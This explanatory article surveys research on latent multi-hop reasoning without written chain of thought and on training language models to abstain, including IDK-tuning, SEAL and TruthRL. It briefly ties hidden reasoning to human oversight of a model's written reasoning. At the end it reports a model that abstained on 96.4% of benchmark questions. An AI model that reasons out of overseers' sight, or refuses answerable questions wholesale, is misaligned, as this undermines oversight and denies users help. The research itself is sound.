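In late 2024, the evidence suggested that latent two-hop reasoning was unreliable even in the best models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models could combine facts about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned LLaMA 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts and found that the models completely failed to combine these facts without written reasoning. The three were interested in oversight, because people can read a model's complex reasoning if the model has to write it out.

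Newer models are much better at combining facts. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of three-hop questions correctly, but no model did much better than chance on four hops. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt rejected any response that included reasoning, though he acknowledged a small chance that he had missed some.

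Part of this performance came from filler, in this case counting from 1 to 300 after the question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score was 46%. A shortage of layers alone doesn't easily explain the gain from filler. At any given layer, a filler token can use only what earlier tokens have computed in the layers below, so it can't return a late result to the early layers. Filler adds parallel computation, and the gain suggests that the model also had too little of that.

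Smaller models can struggle even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored at most about 50% on a simple two-hop question about birth years, where guessing would score 33%. When Greenblatt put the necessary tables in the prompt and repeated them, Claude Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly.

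The largest improvement came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Rohan Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (September 2026) compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts. One required the model to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the prompt described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. The prompts aren't a representative sample, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also found much higher scores on a broader set of tasks that require sequential reasoning, including multi-hop look-ups.

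Subramani believes Astra is a looped model and suggests that looping favors hidden reasoning, perhaps because it gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. Looping would then resemble back-patching built into the model's design. But Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the hidden reasoning to the model's greater intelligence, not to looping, and Sebastian Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, treats reports about its architecture as rumors. Testing the idea would require comparing two large models that differ only in whether they loop, and no such comparison involving Astra is public.

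## Training a model to signal that it does not know

A language model that can't recall or combine the facts it needs will often answer anyway. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. One remedy is abstention, or declining to answer. To abstain at the right times, a model needs a measure of confidence that is high when its answers are right and low when they are wrong. Researchers call this calibration.

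In *I Don't Know*, Cohen and colleagues gave models a new token, [IDK], to produce in place of a doubtful answer. Their method, IDK-tuning, continues a model's pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Unlike some other methods, such as R-Tuning, it doesn't need a set of questions sorted by whether the model can answer them, because the correct token is the one that comes next in the text.

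### How the training target changes

Ordinary pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log p(correct token), which is small when the model gave the correct token a high probability. If the model's most probable token is wrong, IDK-tuning moves part of the target from the correct token to [IDK]. The share it moves is the uncertainty factor, λ:

λ = Π × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most likely token))

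Π is a cap, which the group set at 1/2. The loss then has two parts:

loss = −(1 − λ) log p(correct token) − λ log p([IDK])

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of France", and after "of" the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.4 and "France" 0.1. Then λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1/0.4) = 0.375, so the target probability is 0.625 for "France" and 0.375 for [IDK]. If the model had given "France" 0.3 instead, λ would be 0.125.

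The name "uncertainty factor" is slightly misleading, because λ measures how far the correct token's probability falls below that of the most likely token. If a model confidently gives "Germany" a probability of 0.9 and the correct answer, "France", only 0.01, λ is 0.49, close to its maximum.

With Π at 1/2, the correct token gets at least half of the target, so [IDK] is never the better prediction in a single training example. But if a model can't tell which of ten towns is a person's birthplace, the correct token's share goes to different towns across many examples, while the rest always goes to [IDK]. The model can therefore learn to give [IDK] a higher probability than any one town.

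When the model's top prediction is right, λ is zero and the group adds a penalty of −log(1 − p([IDK])) to the ordinary loss. The penalty is about 0.01 when the probability of [IDK] is 0.01, and about 2.3 when it is 0.9. Without the cap and the penalty, training collapsed, and the model put most of its probability on [IDK] everywhere.

A drawback of using ordinary text is that the loss treats "door" as a mistake after "She opened the" when the text has "letter", even though both words fit and the model isn't missing any knowledge. Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting the method to tokens such as names, where a wrong prediction is more likely to be a factual error. In the interview with the Hasso Plattner Institute, Dobler made a related point about questions with several correct answers and about creative writing, which has no defined right answer.

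### Results with Mistral 7B

The largest model in the study was Mistral 7B, which the group trained on about one billion tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text. They trained another copy on the same text with the ordinary loss. That copy's scores barely changed on average, so the extra text doesn't explain the results below.

The main tests were incomplete factual sentences. For TriviaQA and PopQA, the researchers had GPT-4 turn questions into this form, so that "Where was Michael Jackson born?" became "Michael Jackson was born in". They used three measures:

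- Precision is the share of correct completions among those where the model didn't produce [IDK].
- Recall is the share of correct completions among all the sentences in the test.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

The original model never produces [IDK], so all three equal its accuracy.

| Test set | Original accuracy | IDK-tuning: precision / recall / F1 | Semantic entropy: precision / recall / F1 |
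|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1% | 71.1 / 40.6 / 51.7 | 70.1 / 38.9 / 50.0 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2% | 88.5 / 65.5 / 75.3 | 88.0 / 65.4 / 75.0 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8% | 72.0 / 44.3 / 54.9 | 70.2 / 44.5 / 54.4 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 72.5 / 52.0 / 60.6 | 68.5 / 52.5 / 59.4 |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 78.1 / 20.5 / 32.5 | 68.7 / 20.4 / 31.5 |

On TriviaQA, precision rose from 52.0% to 72.5% while recall stayed at 52.0%. The model gave as many correct answers as before, but its wrong answers fell from 48% of questions to about 20%.

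On PopQA, precision rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but recall fell from 35.5% to 20.5% and F1 from 35.5% to 32.5%. The abstract of *I Don't Know* describes "only a small loss of encoded knowledge", which is fair for TriviaQA but not for PopQA, where the model gave 42% fewer correct answers. Average recall across all five datasets fell from 50.5% to 44.6%.

Even on PopQA, the tuning may be worthwhile. For every 100 questions, the tuned model gave 15 fewer right answers and about 59 fewer wrong ones. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right one does good.

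Recall can also fall without the model losing knowledge, because it may withhold an answer it could have given. The group read 200 of the tuned Mistral's incorrect responses. The original model had been right in 9% of those cases, and in another 16% the tuned model had abstained in words, such as "unknown", without using the token.

### Comparison with semantic entropy

The strongest competing method was semantic entropy, which needs no extra training. In the version that Cohen and colleagues used, the model answers the same question several times and a program groups the answers by meaning. If more than half fall into one group, the program returns an answer from it, and otherwise it abstains. (This is closer to a majority vote than to a calculation of entropy.)

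IDK-tuning had higher precision on every set, but on the three LAMA sets its lead was less than two points. Recall was nearly the same for both methods. The group trained each model only once and reported no error bars, so the half-point lead on T-REx could easily be chance.

Comparing methods by precision can also mislead when they answer different shares of the questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% precision and another that answers 80% with 90% precision. The second model might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers. They recommend comparing methods at the same answer rate.

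Even allowing for this objection, IDK-tuning keeps a narrow lead on PopQA. The tuned model answered about 26% of the questions, compared with 30% for semantic entropy. Even if a stricter rule had brought semantic entropy down to 26% by removing only wrong answers, its precision would have been at most 77.7%, against 78.1% for IDK-tuning. On TriviaQA, a stricter rule could have closed the gap. The choice between the methods may depend more on computation, because semantic entropy requires several answers to every question, whereas IDK-tuning requires a large amount of training once.

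### Small models, long answers and other limits

IDK-tuning worked better in larger models. The group also tested Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and recall and F1 rose with size while precision changed little. In the two smallest models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, recall collapsed. Their initial probability for [IDK] was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss and the parameter changes very large. At the worst point in training, none of the 160-million-parameter model's predictions were correct. Both models partly recovered, and the group suggests that a better starting value for the new token might prevent the problem.

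With BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, precision on the LAMA SQuAD set rose from 9.5% to 80.2%. But the tuned model answered only about 8% of the questions, and recall fell from 9.5% to 6.4%.

The group changed the parts of the loss one at a time to test their effects. Raising Π made Mistral use [IDK] more often where the original model had been wrong, but also slightly more often where it had been right. The penalty reduced these unnecessary abstentions, and so did calculating λ from the model's probabilities instead of fixing it in advance.

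It is less clear how to use [IDK] in long answers. A long passage gives the model many chances to produce the token, so the researchers ignored the token when they tested summarization. Scores fell by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, which is good evidence that the tuned model could still write normally, but the test didn't show whether [IDK] can identify the doubtful parts of a summary. Cohen and colleagues also warn that a tuned model may avoid answers that are rare in its training data, which could worsen existing biases.

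### Later work on abstention tokens

*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the IDK loss for fine-tuning on questions and answers. Its method, SEAL, uses the same formula for λ, the same cap of 1/2 and the same kind of penalty, with a token called [REJ]. A program compares several possible continuations and marks down those in which [REJ] has a high probability. The signal can therefore guide long answers too, even though the model normally doesn't output [REJ].

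On PopQA, Llama 3 8B scored 32.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.0% with SEAL. For biographies, SEAL raised a measure of factual accuracy from 25.0 to 29.8, still below the 33.1 the model had scored before any fine-tuning. The group tried caps from 0.3 to 0.9, and 0.5 worked best, which supports the value Cohen and colleagues had chosen without tuning. When SEAL's model could refuse to answer, it did better than R-Tuning, but the researchers didn't compare it with IDK-tuning.

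*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) criticizes IDK-tuning and SEAL for deciding token by token whether to signal that the model does not know, which forces a trade-off between accuracy and refusal. Its own method samples five answers from the model to each training question. If all five are wrong, the method adds an IDK token after the correct answer in the training data, so the model learns to answer and then add the token as a warning. On the HaluEval test, 92.1% of the answers with a warning were wrong, and 11.4% of the right answers carried one. Accuracy was 29.8%, compared with 31.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Unlike IDK-tuning, this method needs training questions with known answers.

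*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025), which shares two authors with the [IDK] paper, later examined the tuned Mistral. Simple classifiers were trained to predict from a model's hidden representations whether its answer would be correct. The paper concludes that IDK-tuning significantly improves these predictions, but its detailed results are mixed. Using the best layer for each of 16 datasets, the classifiers were more accurate on the tuned model than on the original for seven datasets and less accurate for nine. Their average accuracy was 67.3% on the tuned model and 68.9% on the original. Accuracy rose on PopQA and fell on TriviaQA.

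Perhaps more importantly, the classifiers' success on untuned models suggests that ordinary pretraining already gives a model some information about when it is likely to be wrong. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models often detect internally that a problem has no solution but still don't abstain.

### Incentives to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations to both pretraining and the way developers grade models. A model trained to imitate text will make errors about arbitrary facts, even if that text is free of errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. IDK-tuning intervenes during pretraining by giving the model something to predict besides a guess.

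Most benchmarks reward guessing, because a correct answer earns one point while an abstention earns zero, the same as an error. Under this rule, a model's score is its recall. The tuned Mistral's PopQA score would drop from 35.5% to 20.5%, with no credit for the wrong answers it avoided. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored. They published a version of this argument in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

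Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, can change the incentive directly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way abstained on 41.0% of questions and got 10.3% wrong. That leaves about 49% answered correctly, down from 67.5% for the original model.

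TruthRL, another reinforcement-learning method, gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Zhang and colleagues compared it with semantic entropy at equal answer rates. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL's model abstained and 84.6% of those rejected using semantic entropy. TruthRL's advantage came from more accurate answers, so Zhang and colleagues trained models only for accuracy and used a separate program to decide when to withhold an answer. This combination's error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's.

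They didn't test IDK-tuning, but their result challenges it. A developer can adjust a separate program's threshold after training, whereas Cohen and colleagues report only one answer rate for each tuned model. It would be useful to know whether IDK-tuning produces better decisions about when to abstain than a separate program does at the same answer rate.

Making models larger hasn't reliably solved the problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time and found that size helped little, while training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. More recent models may abstain too much. *FinCutBench* (2026) tested five models on multiple-choice questions about financial events from January to September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was right 53.8% of the time when it had to choose an answer. When it was given an "I don't know" option, it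 abstained on 96.4% of questions and got 98.4% of the rest right. GPT-5.6 Terra abstained on 63.7% and still got almost half of the rest wrong.
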